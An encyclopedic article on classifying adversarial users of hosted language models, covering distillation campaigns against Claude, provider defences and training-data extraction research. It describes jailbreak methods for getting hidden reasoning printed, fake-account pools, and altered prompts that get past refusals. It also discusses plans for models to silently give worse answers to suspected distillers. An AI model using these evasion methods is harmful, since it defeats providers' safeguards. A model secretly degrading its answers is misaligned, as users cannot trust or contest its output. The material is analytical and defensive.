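# Types of adversarial users of large language models

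## What a provider sees, and how adversarial users have been classified

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to text. Most people who use the strongest models don't have their own copy. They send requests over the internet to the provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it. Some of them are adversarial users, who use the service against the provider's rules or against the interests of others. They copy the model to build a rival, get it to answer what it should refuse, run fake accounts, spend a stranger's money with a stolen key, try to extract private data, overload the servers, or use ordinary answers to commit fraud. The provider can't see anyone's purpose directly, so its staff have to work out from logs who is probably doing what.

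### Routes of access and what they leave in the logs

People reach a hosted model by roughly four routes. The familiar one is a chat account, which a person opens with an email address or phone number, and perhaps a payment card, and uses through a web page or an app. Developers mostly use an application programming interface (API), through which their own programs send requests. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies which account to bill. Many companies rent the same models through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, which handles the contract and the bill. Others buy from a reseller, which forwards its customers' requests through its own account.

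The routes differ most in how much the provider knows about who is asking. For a chat account, the provider has sign-up details and often a payment record. A key identifies its owner, who may not be the person sending the request. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, lists an attacker who steals a key and makes requests as the legitimate user. When a customer uses a cloud platform, their identity may be in the platform's records instead of the provider's. Hundreds of people using a reseller can look like one busy customer to the provider.

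A provider can record what users do more easily than who they are. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) proposes a way to detect abuse at an imaginary provider and sorts the available signals by how much processing they need. The simplest include the number of requests in a session (one account's continuous stretch of requests), the session's length, the gaps between requests, how much those gaps vary, and the number of refusals. The provider also counts tokens, the units it bills by, each about three quarters of an English word. The network address shows whether a request came from a data centre or through a VPN, a service that hides the sender's address.

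Other signals exist only after a second model has processed the text. They include a safety score for the prompt, its perplexity (how unpredictable the wording is to a language model), how much the structure of the questions varies, and how much new subject matter the session covers. Lee also puts the rate of tool use in this group. Tool calls, which are a model's requests to run a search, open a file or execute code, can be logged in detail. Elastic (2025), which sells log-search software, describes integrations that collect prompts, responses, and the parameters and returned data of tool calls. The last group of signals comes from comparing accounts, such as how many share an address or a device and how quickly related accounts registered.

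Some of these signals are more reliable than others. A request count is exact, but a safety score comes from a classifier (a model that assigns an input to a category) and can be wrong, so Lee gives the detector only noisy versions of such scores. Together the signals form a behavioural profile, the pattern of activity typical of a kind of user. Lee assumes that payment and identity checks, which happen earlier, filter out most automated and low-effort abuse, so that adversarial accounts make up at most a few percent of the total.

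### Who counts as an adversarial user

The definition needs both halves. A competitor who trains a model on another company's answers may pay every bill and hurt nobody except the provider, and is adversarial only because the rules forbid it. Conversely, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, studied reported abuse of generative AI and found uses with real potential for harm that broke no terms of service, such as mass-produced junk content and political messages that do not disclose their use of AI.

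Marchal and colleagues define misuse as deliberate, which excludes accidents and malfunctions. It seems right to require intent for adversarial users too, though this makes the category harder to apply. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, notes in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in its list of risks, that a user can trigger unexpected behaviour in a model by accident. The log may look much the same whether or not the user meant to do it.

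An adversarial user is also different from someone who attacks a user. The main source of confusion is prompt injection, in which text that reaches a model changes its behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates direct attacks, where the attacker is the system's primary user, from indirect prompt injection. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads for someone else. This attacker may have no account with the provider. The provider's records show an honest customer's session going wrong, and suspending that customer's account would penalise the victim of the attack.

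Counterfeit services belong in the same category, because their operators commit crimes against users and may never send the real model a request. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (2023) describes fake copies of ChatGPT that harvest card numbers and passwords from people who sign up.

### Lee's eight classes

Lee, who works at the New York Machine Learning Research Guild, classifies every session as benign or adversarial, and sorts the adversarial ones by type. The type determines which team at Five Elements Inc., an imaginary company, receives the case.

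| Class | What it covers | Team that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Competitors extracting the model's capabilities | Legal and policy |
| Data extraction | Taking out training data, personal information or the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) | Legal and policy |
| Jailbreak | Getting past the model's safety restrictions | Trust and safety |
| Harmful use | Extortion, malware, ransomware sold as a service | Trust and safety |
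| Agentic misuse | Turning the model's tools into a platform for attacks | Trust and safety |
| Bot farm | Coordinated fake accounts | Platform integrity |
| Denial of service | Unbounded consumption, floods of tokens | Platform integrity |
| Credential abuse | Stolen keys, and passing other people's traffic through them | Security |
| Multi-surface (campaigns only) | A coordinated operation that combines several of the above | Threat intelligence |
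| Benign | Honest use | No action |

The right-hand column is the best reason to have this many labels. Lawyers can write to a competitor but can do very little about a flood of tokens. The consequences of a mistake also vary. According to Lee, missing a distillation case lets a rival ship the provider's capability, while a false alarm causes needless friction for a good customer. Lee also divides honest users into casual users, power users, developers, enterprises and researchers. This is sensible because a developer's program running all night looks very different from a person asking for a recipe.

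The scheme is a single author's proposal, not an established standard. Lee tested it on simulated sessions for a fictional company. Lee describes each class in one line and gives no rule for classifying a case that fits two. Some classes are defined by the method of attack and others by its goal. Lee also keeps each simulated adversarial account in one role throughout, but acknowledges that real operators change course mid-campaign.

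### What other schemes sort

Several better-known lists cover some of the same ground, and at first sight they look like rivals to Lee's. Mostly they answer other questions.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications classifies vulnerabilities in products built on top of models. Its readers are the developers and security teams who build those products. The 2025 list includes improper output handling, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) and misinformation, none of which requires a hostile user. A new edition replaced it in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

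A list of weaknesses can group together users whom a list of users would separate. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers both an attacker who runs up ruinous bills and one who uses a model's answers to train a copy. This grouping makes sense for the developer because both attackers exploit the same missing limit on requests, but Lee sends the first to platform integrity and the second to the lawyers. The 2026 edition keeps them together. Its definition of unbounded consumption covers outages, costs and model cloning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

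NIST's taxonomy starts from what the attacker wants. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues name four objectives:

- availability breakdown, which disrupts other people's access to the system;
- integrity violation, which makes the system produce what the attacker wants in place of what it is for;
- privacy compromise, which obtains restricted information about the training data, the model or the material it has access to;
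- misuse enablement, which gets round the restrictions that the owner has placed on outputs.

They then sort by what the attacker can control: the training data, the queries, the outside documents a model will read, or the model itself. A technique that serves several objectives can appear in several places. Three of Lee's classes fit easily, with denial of service under availability, data extraction under privacy and jailbreaking under misuse enablement. Harmful use fits badly, because NIST's misuse enablement category covers getting round a restriction and deliberately leaves open what the attacker does next. A fraudster whose requests are never refused has therefore carried out no attack in this sense. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) also sorts by objective, but puts jailbreaking, fraud and malware into a single misuse class.

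The fraudster whose requests the model doesn't refuse is typical of the cases studied by Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and two other Google units. They collected 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted them by tactic. Some tactics exploit what a system can do, such as impersonating a real person or running fake online personas, while others compromise the system itself. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting a system's capabilities, and most needed little technical skill. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27 percent), followed by making money from products and services (21 percent) and fraud (18 percent).

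Almost all of this would fall into Lee's harmful-use class, whose one-line description mentions extortion and malware but not influence campaigns. However, the proportions don't apply to an LLM provider, because only 78 of the 258 links the study records between a tactic and a medium involve text. The rest involve images, audio and video.

A fourth scheme classifies attacks described in research papers. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), all at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract attack descriptions from 932 papers from 2023 to 2026. After merging duplicates (one well-known attack had 29 names), they had 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, which they filed under 507 headings. They placed each heading in a grid of four targets by six techniques. The targets are bypassing safety training, hijacking systems and tools, extracting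 information, and disrupting service. Each technique column corresponds to the layer of defence the attack gets round. An attack falls under the first target if it succeeds through what the model writes, and under the second if it needs the model to take an action. Lee could use a similar test to tell harmful use from agentic misuse.

Of the 507 headings, 377 concern bypassing safety training and 27 concern disrupting service. So the research literature is mostly about jailbreaks, while the news reports that Marchal and colleagues gathered are mostly about people who didn't need one. Both samples are slanted, because researchers publish new techniques and journalists report harm that somebody noticed. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world compromises of AI systems and warn that jailbreaks may well happen without publicity. OWASP's 2026 list has a related problem. Infosecurity Magazine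 reports that prompt injection would miss the top ten on incident counts alone, which OWASP attributes to teams working hard to stop it, so that few clean cases reach a public database. None of these sources shows how common any class is among a provider's customers.

The clearest advantage of sorting users instead of attacks is that it covers bot farms and stolen keys. NIST's taxonomy deals with attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and Iyer and colleagues restrict theirs to attacks that arrive through the model's input. A fake account that asks ordinary questions fits neither, because the text of its requests can be harmless and the problem is who sends them and who is billed. But an engineer learns far less about what to repair from Lee's label "jailbreak" than from a cell in the grid of Iyer and colleagues.

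### Prompts, sessions, accounts and campaigns

Studying users requires deciding how much of each user's activity to judge at once. Lee argues that a single request carries almost no information. A prompt that trips a safety filter could come from a curious researcher, a typing error or the first probe of a jailbreak, and there is no way to tell which from the prompt alone.

Across a session, a provider can see whether refusals accumulate, whether the wording gradually changes or follows a template, and whether requests arrive at even intervals, as with a program, or irregular ones, as with a person. In the sample rows from Lee's simulated log, a denial-of-service session contains 382 requests about half a second apart, while a benign session contains six requests about 23 seconds apart. The jailbreak session in the same sample has five requests 30 seconds apart, so on timing alone it looks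 like a person chatting.

Lee chose to classify sessions rather than accounts because a verdict on an account's whole history hides when an attack began. The proposed detector still uses summaries of the account's previous seven days, and Lee observes that human analysts judge accounts rather than individual sessions. How far back a verdict should reach depends on the class, so two sessions with identical logs can have opposite labels. Lee treats a distillation account as malicious from its first day, even though its early sessions are deliberately made to look like casual use. For jailbreaks, the earlier sessions keep their benign label because the user may really have been just curious at that point.

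Some patterns are invisible even in an account's complete history. Lee cites a disclosure by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a keen honest user could match. The evidence of a coordinated campaign is in what the accounts share, which may be addresses, devices, registration dates or a subject divided among them. Lee's multi-surface type exists only across accounts. In the simulation, such a campaign assigns about 35 percent of its accounts to jailbreaking, 30 percent to distillation, 20 percent to agentic misuse and 15 percent to innocent-looking cover traffic, so no single account shows the whole operation. Lee therefore leaves the type out of the session-level detector.

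Links between accounts can also mislead. Thousands of students at a university may share a few network addresses, and the whole first-year class may register in the same week, so their accounts can look as if one person controls them. Treating one account as one person is the opposite error. A reseller's account combines requests from many people, honest and otherwise, and a stolen key mixes the thief's requests with the owner's. In both cases the account is the wrong unit for judging intent, but it is usually what the provider can suspend.

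## Distillation of a model by its competitors

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large set of questions or tasks, saves the answers and trains the student to imitate them, so that it picks up some of the teacher's ability. The developer does not need the teacher's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which companies guard closely, so a competitor can distill a model through ordinary accounts.

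### When distillation is legitimate

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Some also let customers distil their models. OpenAI offers businesses tools to train custom versions of its models, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3.

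Definitions of illegitimate distillation vary. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it by covert or indirect access and, often, a breach of the developer's terms. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), counts only covert, industrial-scale campaigns to replicate a model without authorisation, which would exclude a rival who signed up openly and copied a little. CNAS counts only copying for the benefit of a foreign adversary, so its definition would exclude an American start-up that copied Claude through fake accounts. Lee's category covers any competitor. Authorisation seems the most useful test for a provider that has to sort its users, because the same terms bind copiers of any size or nationality.

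### Why copiers want the reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is more valuable to a copier than the answer. A student model trained only on final answers has to infer the steps that lead to them. A trace contains those steps, so the student can learn a procedure and use it on problems the copier never asked about. Anthropic reports that in its own research a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. It adds that the teacher model's safeguards don't carry over.

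Providers responded by hiding the reasoning traces. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI accused it of obtaining hidden traces by jailbreaking. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, recalls this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and thinks Google probably also stopped showing users Gemini's traces for fear of distillation. Anthropic gives customers a summary and returns the full trace only in encrypted form. The customer's program sends the encrypted trace back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning.

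Competitors copying a model now try to make it write its hidden reasoning into the visible answer. Anthropic describes requests to translate earlier reasoning into other languages, and attempts to move encrypted reasoning into a new session and have the model write it out there. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. These are jailbreaking methods, although the requests don't ask for anything dangerous.

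A rival can also use a stronger model to generate new practice tasks, remove errors from training data, and grade a student model's work, according to CNAS. Grading matters because developers now train models partly by setting them hard problems and rewarding success. A short program can check a sum, but only a capable model can judge whether the student has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language. For grading, the rival needs only the stronger model's verdicts, not its reasoning traces.

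### The campaigns that providers have described

OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of running multi-stage pipelines to copy its models. Mahmood described the memo in testimony to the same committee in April. Google disclosed a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, the first in February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the second in September. The table gives Anthropic's figures, counted in exchanges, each of which is a request and the model's reply.

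| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | What the company sought or did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |
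| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own customers' conversations through Claude |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Relayed customers' requests, extracted reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, data cleaning, grading |
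| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Relayed customers' requests, extracted reasoning traces |

Alibaba's campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each with a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, when the count was 29 million queries, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*.

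Moonshot forwarded requests from customers who believed they were using its Kimi model to Anthropic, gave them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of those answers for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek selected requests from people using certain coding tools and forwarded those. Neither company's customers probably knew. The forwarded material included surveillance footage from cameras in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions and ran them through Claude afterwards, but it seems not to have given Claude's answers to anyone.

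Relaying is hard to classify because it is partly distillation and partly unlicensed resale, and the questions come from real people who want answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of between five and six a day per account. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 a day at their peak, so a rule based on volume per account would catch them but miss Moonshot's.

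Some competitors collect other people's conversations with a model, so the developer has no distillation session to classify. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries such as third-party apps. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company to collect the customers' exchanges. Anthropic cites as evidence that the service hid its owner and sold access only to American models, not to MiniMax's own. This is suggestive, but a company might hide its ownership of such a business for other reasons.

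### The US agencies' advisory and the Chinese replies

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the models each one copied. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, for example, of campaigns against Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok since late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of how these companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

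The advisory extends the accusations to more companies and victims, but it isn't wholly independent of what Anthropic had already published. It cites industry disclosures about proxy networks, services that pass many customers' requests through accounts they control. On the Chinese state's role, the agencies write only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

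Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, traces of the infrastructure behind the accounts, and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check most of this because the evidence is in private logs. Several American companies and three agencies agree, so a wholesale mistake is unlikely, but the exact counts of exchanges come only from Anthropic.

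China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory's claims as groundless, described distillation as a common practice worldwide, accused the United States of "double standards" and threatened countermeasures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength. None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

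The agencies and Anthropic accept that distillation is common and object to fake accounts and evasion, so the "common practice" reply doesn't address their main charge. The complaint about double standards is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) noted when Anthropic made its first accusations that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its own use of about 500,000 books.

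American law protects providers less than the word "theft" suggests. The Institute for Law & AI argues that distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim. It also warns that if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, the concept would have no limit. False identities and misrepresented credentials give providers a stronger case. If that's right, evidence of how an account was opened will be more useful to the lawyers who receive Lee's distillation cases than evidence of the prompts sent from it.

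### How much copying contributes

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report from November, found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic made a similar claim in February and used it to defend US limits on chip exports. Critics of the limits cite fast Chinese progress as proof that they don't work. Anthropic replies that much of the progress is copied, and that copying at scale also takes advanced chips. Because it supports the limits, Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate of how much was copied.

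In the most concrete outside estimate, Lambert put the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account at between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the about 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the stage of training in which its R1 model learned to imitate good solutions. CNAS concludes that even a third of the copied total would be orders of magnitude larger.

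Splitting Lambert's range evenly three ways gives DeepSeek 50 to 133 billion tokens. That is 8 to 21 times R1's set, or about one order of magnitude, so the claim is too strong even on that assumption. But DeepSeek was responsible for only about 1 percent of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, its share would be roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which is smaller than R1's set. The later campaigns could have produced far more. If DeepSeek's exchanges in July 2026 were of similar length, two weeks of them would contain more than 100 billion tokens.

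The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a competitor benefits. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning data that Zhipu had already copied. Anthropic says that in its own tests it found large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Epoch AI measured meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks in publicly available distilled models.

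Measuring how distillation affected a particular Chinese model would require training that model twice, with and without the copied data. According to CNAS, nobody outside the company has done this because outsiders lack access to the base model, the company's own data and the copied data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision to spend limited resources on commercially useful skills.

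CNAS relies partly on the companies' behaviour, arguing that competent companies in a fierce market wouldn't go to such trouble for nothing. That seems right, and it shows that the companies expect a benefit, but not how large the benefit is or how far behind they would be without it.

### What a distiller looks like in the logs

Anthropic says the hallmarks of distillation are a huge volume of prompts concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and subject matter that matches what is most valuable for training. Its example is a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which is unremarkable until hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. DeepSeek's accounts also sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods.

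Distillers follow new releases closely. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest developers also try a new model on its first day, so a switch by one account is weak evidence of distillation, but it becomes much stronger when hundreds of accounts switch together. The US agencies add that a new account deserves attention if it goes straight to maximum use without a learning period. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies also treat usage far out of proportion to the subscription as a sign.

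A model's developer may lack the data it needs to detect distillation. CNAS notes that when someone uses Claude through Amazon's cloud platform, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers. If a competitor spreads its campaign over several platforms, each platform has a record of only part of it.

Lee tests how well a single session can identify a distiller by comparing a distiller with a benign power user, the kind of customer distillers most resemble. The numbers are settings in Lee's simulation, not measurements of real accounts.

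| Feature | Active distiller | Benign power user | Lee's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | About 4 | About 5 | Overlap |
| Requests per session | About 33 | About 25 | Overlap |
| Share of use through the API | 95% | 25% | Separable |
| Average gap between requests | About 3 seconds | About 12 seconds | Partly separable |
| Variation in the gap (standard deviation) | About 8 seconds | About 45 seconds | Key signal |
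| Average perplexity of prompts | About 0.0 | About 0.2 | Overlap |
| Variation in perplexity | About 0.15 | About 0.8 | Separable |
| Variety in question structure | About 0.25 | About 0.43 | Separable |
| Safety score | About 0.03 | About 0.04 | Overlap |
| New subject matter per session | About 0.50 | About 0.20 | Separable |
| Tokens per session | About 1,800 | About 3,000 | Overlap |

A distiller asks similarly worded questions about one new area after another, while a power user asks varied questions about a narrow set of interests. The amount of use and the apparent harmlessness of the content are poor ways to distinguish them. Timing also seems less reliable than phrasing and breadth. The gaps between a distiller's questions vary less in seconds, but they are also shorter. Relative to the average gap, the difference in variation shrinks to about 2.7 for the distiller against 3.8 for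 the power user, and a distiller could remove it by adding random pauses.

The row for tokens is hard to reconcile with the real campaigns. In Lee's simulation, a session of 33 requests uses 1,800 tokens, or about 55 per request. Lambert's estimate for the campaigns against Claude implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so one real exchange would use several times as many tokens as a whole simulated session.

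A larger problem is that the example covers only what Lee calls epistemic distillation, in which the copier works through a model's knowledge subject by subject. In orchestration distillation, the copier gives the model elaborate tasks involving many tools and records the actions it takes. Lee says this has a very different signature, with long chains of tool calls and almost no variety in the questions. Most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted coding, tool use and agentic work, so the table is a worse match for the better-documented kind of distiller.

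Lee's campaigns are also small, averaging about 12 accounts. Their early phase of casual-looking use usually lasts a week or two, so a rule that looks for new accounts running at full speed would miss them. Lee assumes that a provider ever identifies only 10 percent of distillation sessions, with a median delay of 90 days, about three times the length of the typical active phase. Real providers are sometimes faster, since Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

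### Researchers and other honest look-alikes

A company that tests AI models for a living is harder to distinguish from a distiller than a power user is. Its program sends questions in a fixed format, through the API, at a steady pace, across as many subjects as possible, and moves to each new model on the day of release. It could match Lee's distiller on every row that Lee marks as separable. SecureWorld raises the same difficulty about benchmarking and large corporate customers. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which Lee's table omits, would be a more useful sign here, because someone who is scoring answers has little use for that reasoning. Anthropic has built detectors for such attempts.

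Academics who train on model outputs are closer still, because they are distilling. Suppose a doctoral student collects 50,000 answers from Claude to train a small model for a thesis. The method is the same as Alibaba's, and the prompts may be just as repetitive. But the student works at a smaller scale, uses one account in their own name, and has a different purpose, which the log doesn't record. Lee's definition excludes the student, who competes with nobody, though the provider's terms may still forbid the work. The provider could resolve many such cases by asking the user. Lambert notes that some prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's visible traces, so when Google hid them, both researchers and rivals lost access.

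A user with a university address may still be an adversary. Anthropic reported in February that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and it tightened its checks on all three.

In June 2026 these worries led to a public dispute. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that visibly passed suspected distillation requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. For requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, it planned to make the answers worse without telling users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry, much of it from people who feared for academic research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that no clear line separates frontier development from other AI research, including safety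 research. Anthropic backed down within days. Willison (2026) quotes its apology, which called invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users whenever a safeguard took effect.

Three months later the US agencies recommended that providers silently downgrade their answers to suspected distillers, reasoning that a copier who learns of the downgrade will find a way around it. Under the recommendation, safety researchers and outside evaluators would be told about any changes, but the provider would first have to identify them. *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that officials accepted that downgrading could affect legitimate users. Customers who are wrongly blocked can complain, but those who get subtly worse answers may never find out, so the provider loses its best way of discovering the mistake.

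### The defences of autumn 2026

In October Anthropic announced a different approach, aimed mainly at reasoning traces. Part of it restricts how encrypted reasoning can be reused. Copiers had learned to edit the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would decrypt its reasoning and print it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error unless each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it, so a copier whose account Anthropic has banned can't continue saved conversations from a new, unlinked account.

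The second part is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. In such designs, the first stage usually takes little compute and screens everything, and a more careful second stage examines whatever the first one flags. The third part penalizes repeated attempts with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, so a copier who tries thousands of phrasings to find one that works also pays for the ones that are blocked.

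Anthropic reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of benign cases. The drop in extraction is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. The figure also covers only reasoning, and a rival can still use Claude's ordinary answers to grade a student model or clean its data.

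Competitors deterred from copying one model can also switch to another, including one from a different provider. Anthropic observed that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's skill at cyber tasks, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

The practical effect of a 0.1 percent false positive rate depends on whether the classifier judges accounts or single requests. If it judges accounts, it wrongly flags one honest customer in 1,000. If it judges requests, an honest developer whose program sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked every day, assuming errors are spread evenly. They probably aren't, because classifiers tend to make more mistakes on the honest users who most resemble their targets, such as evaluators and people who study reasoning.

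Honest developers also face problems that don't come from classifier mistakes. Many programs edit a conversation while it is running to shorten it, add reminders or change the available tools, and the new check rejects those edits. A developer can rewrite the program using features Anthropic provides for this, or let the API discard the affected reasoning. The model then continues without that reasoning and may use many more tokens. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything. Anthropic at first applied the check only to API accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw the most distillation, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the check applies to every API account.

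## Extraction of data that a model or service holds

Someone who extracts data wants specific text that the provider did not mean to release, such as a passage that the model memorised in training, a person's phone number, or an operator's hidden system prompt. This differs from distillation, in which a competitor wants the model's abilities.

### The test by target

Extraction differs from distillation in that the attacker needs specific data and cannot use a substitute. An extractor who wants a phone number needs the real one, whereas a distiller who requests a worked physics solution can use any correct one. A distiller can therefore succeed without recovering any secret, and the data an extractor recovers may not help anyone build a better model. Harvesting hidden reasoning traces counts as distillation even though the traces are secret, because a copier can use one good trace as readily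 as another.

Extraction also differs from an ordinary data breach. *LLM in the Middle* mentions that problems in ChatGPT's open-source components leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details. That fault was in the software around the model, and no one had to prompt the model to reveal the data. Models hold sensitive text mainly because they were trained on the public internet, which contains personal details and API keys published by mistake. Some have also had further training, called fine-tuning, on a company's private documents. A leak of those documents is probably worse, since they were never public.

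### How researchers test for memorisation

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model does not store its training text as files, but it memorises a small part of that text well enough that it can reproduce it word for word.

The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. Extraction succeeds if the model produces the other 50 tokens (about 38 words) exactly. An exact match of that length is extremely unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage.

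The test has two weaknesses when the target is a commercial chatbot. Chatbots usually reply to text rather than continue it, so the test can fail even if the model has memorized the text. Providers also rarely disclose their training data, so researchers have to compare the output with a large collection of text that the provider probably used.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this kind of extraction, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early, openly released OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 that the model seemed to predict suspiciously well. They checked these against the web and the training data and confirmed 604 memorised passages, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses.

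In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues found that a strange, repetitive request made ChatGPT, a commercial service, stop behaving like a chatbot and print training text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters. They could not choose what came out, so the method was poorly suited to finding a particular person's details.

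### Books from production models

In the summer of 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tried to extract thirteen whole books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the team sent them randomly altered versions until one worked.

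The scoring was strict. A program looked for stretches of words that appeared in the same order in the book and the output, joined stretches separated by only a few words, and discarded anything shorter than 100 words. The score is

recall = m / |B|

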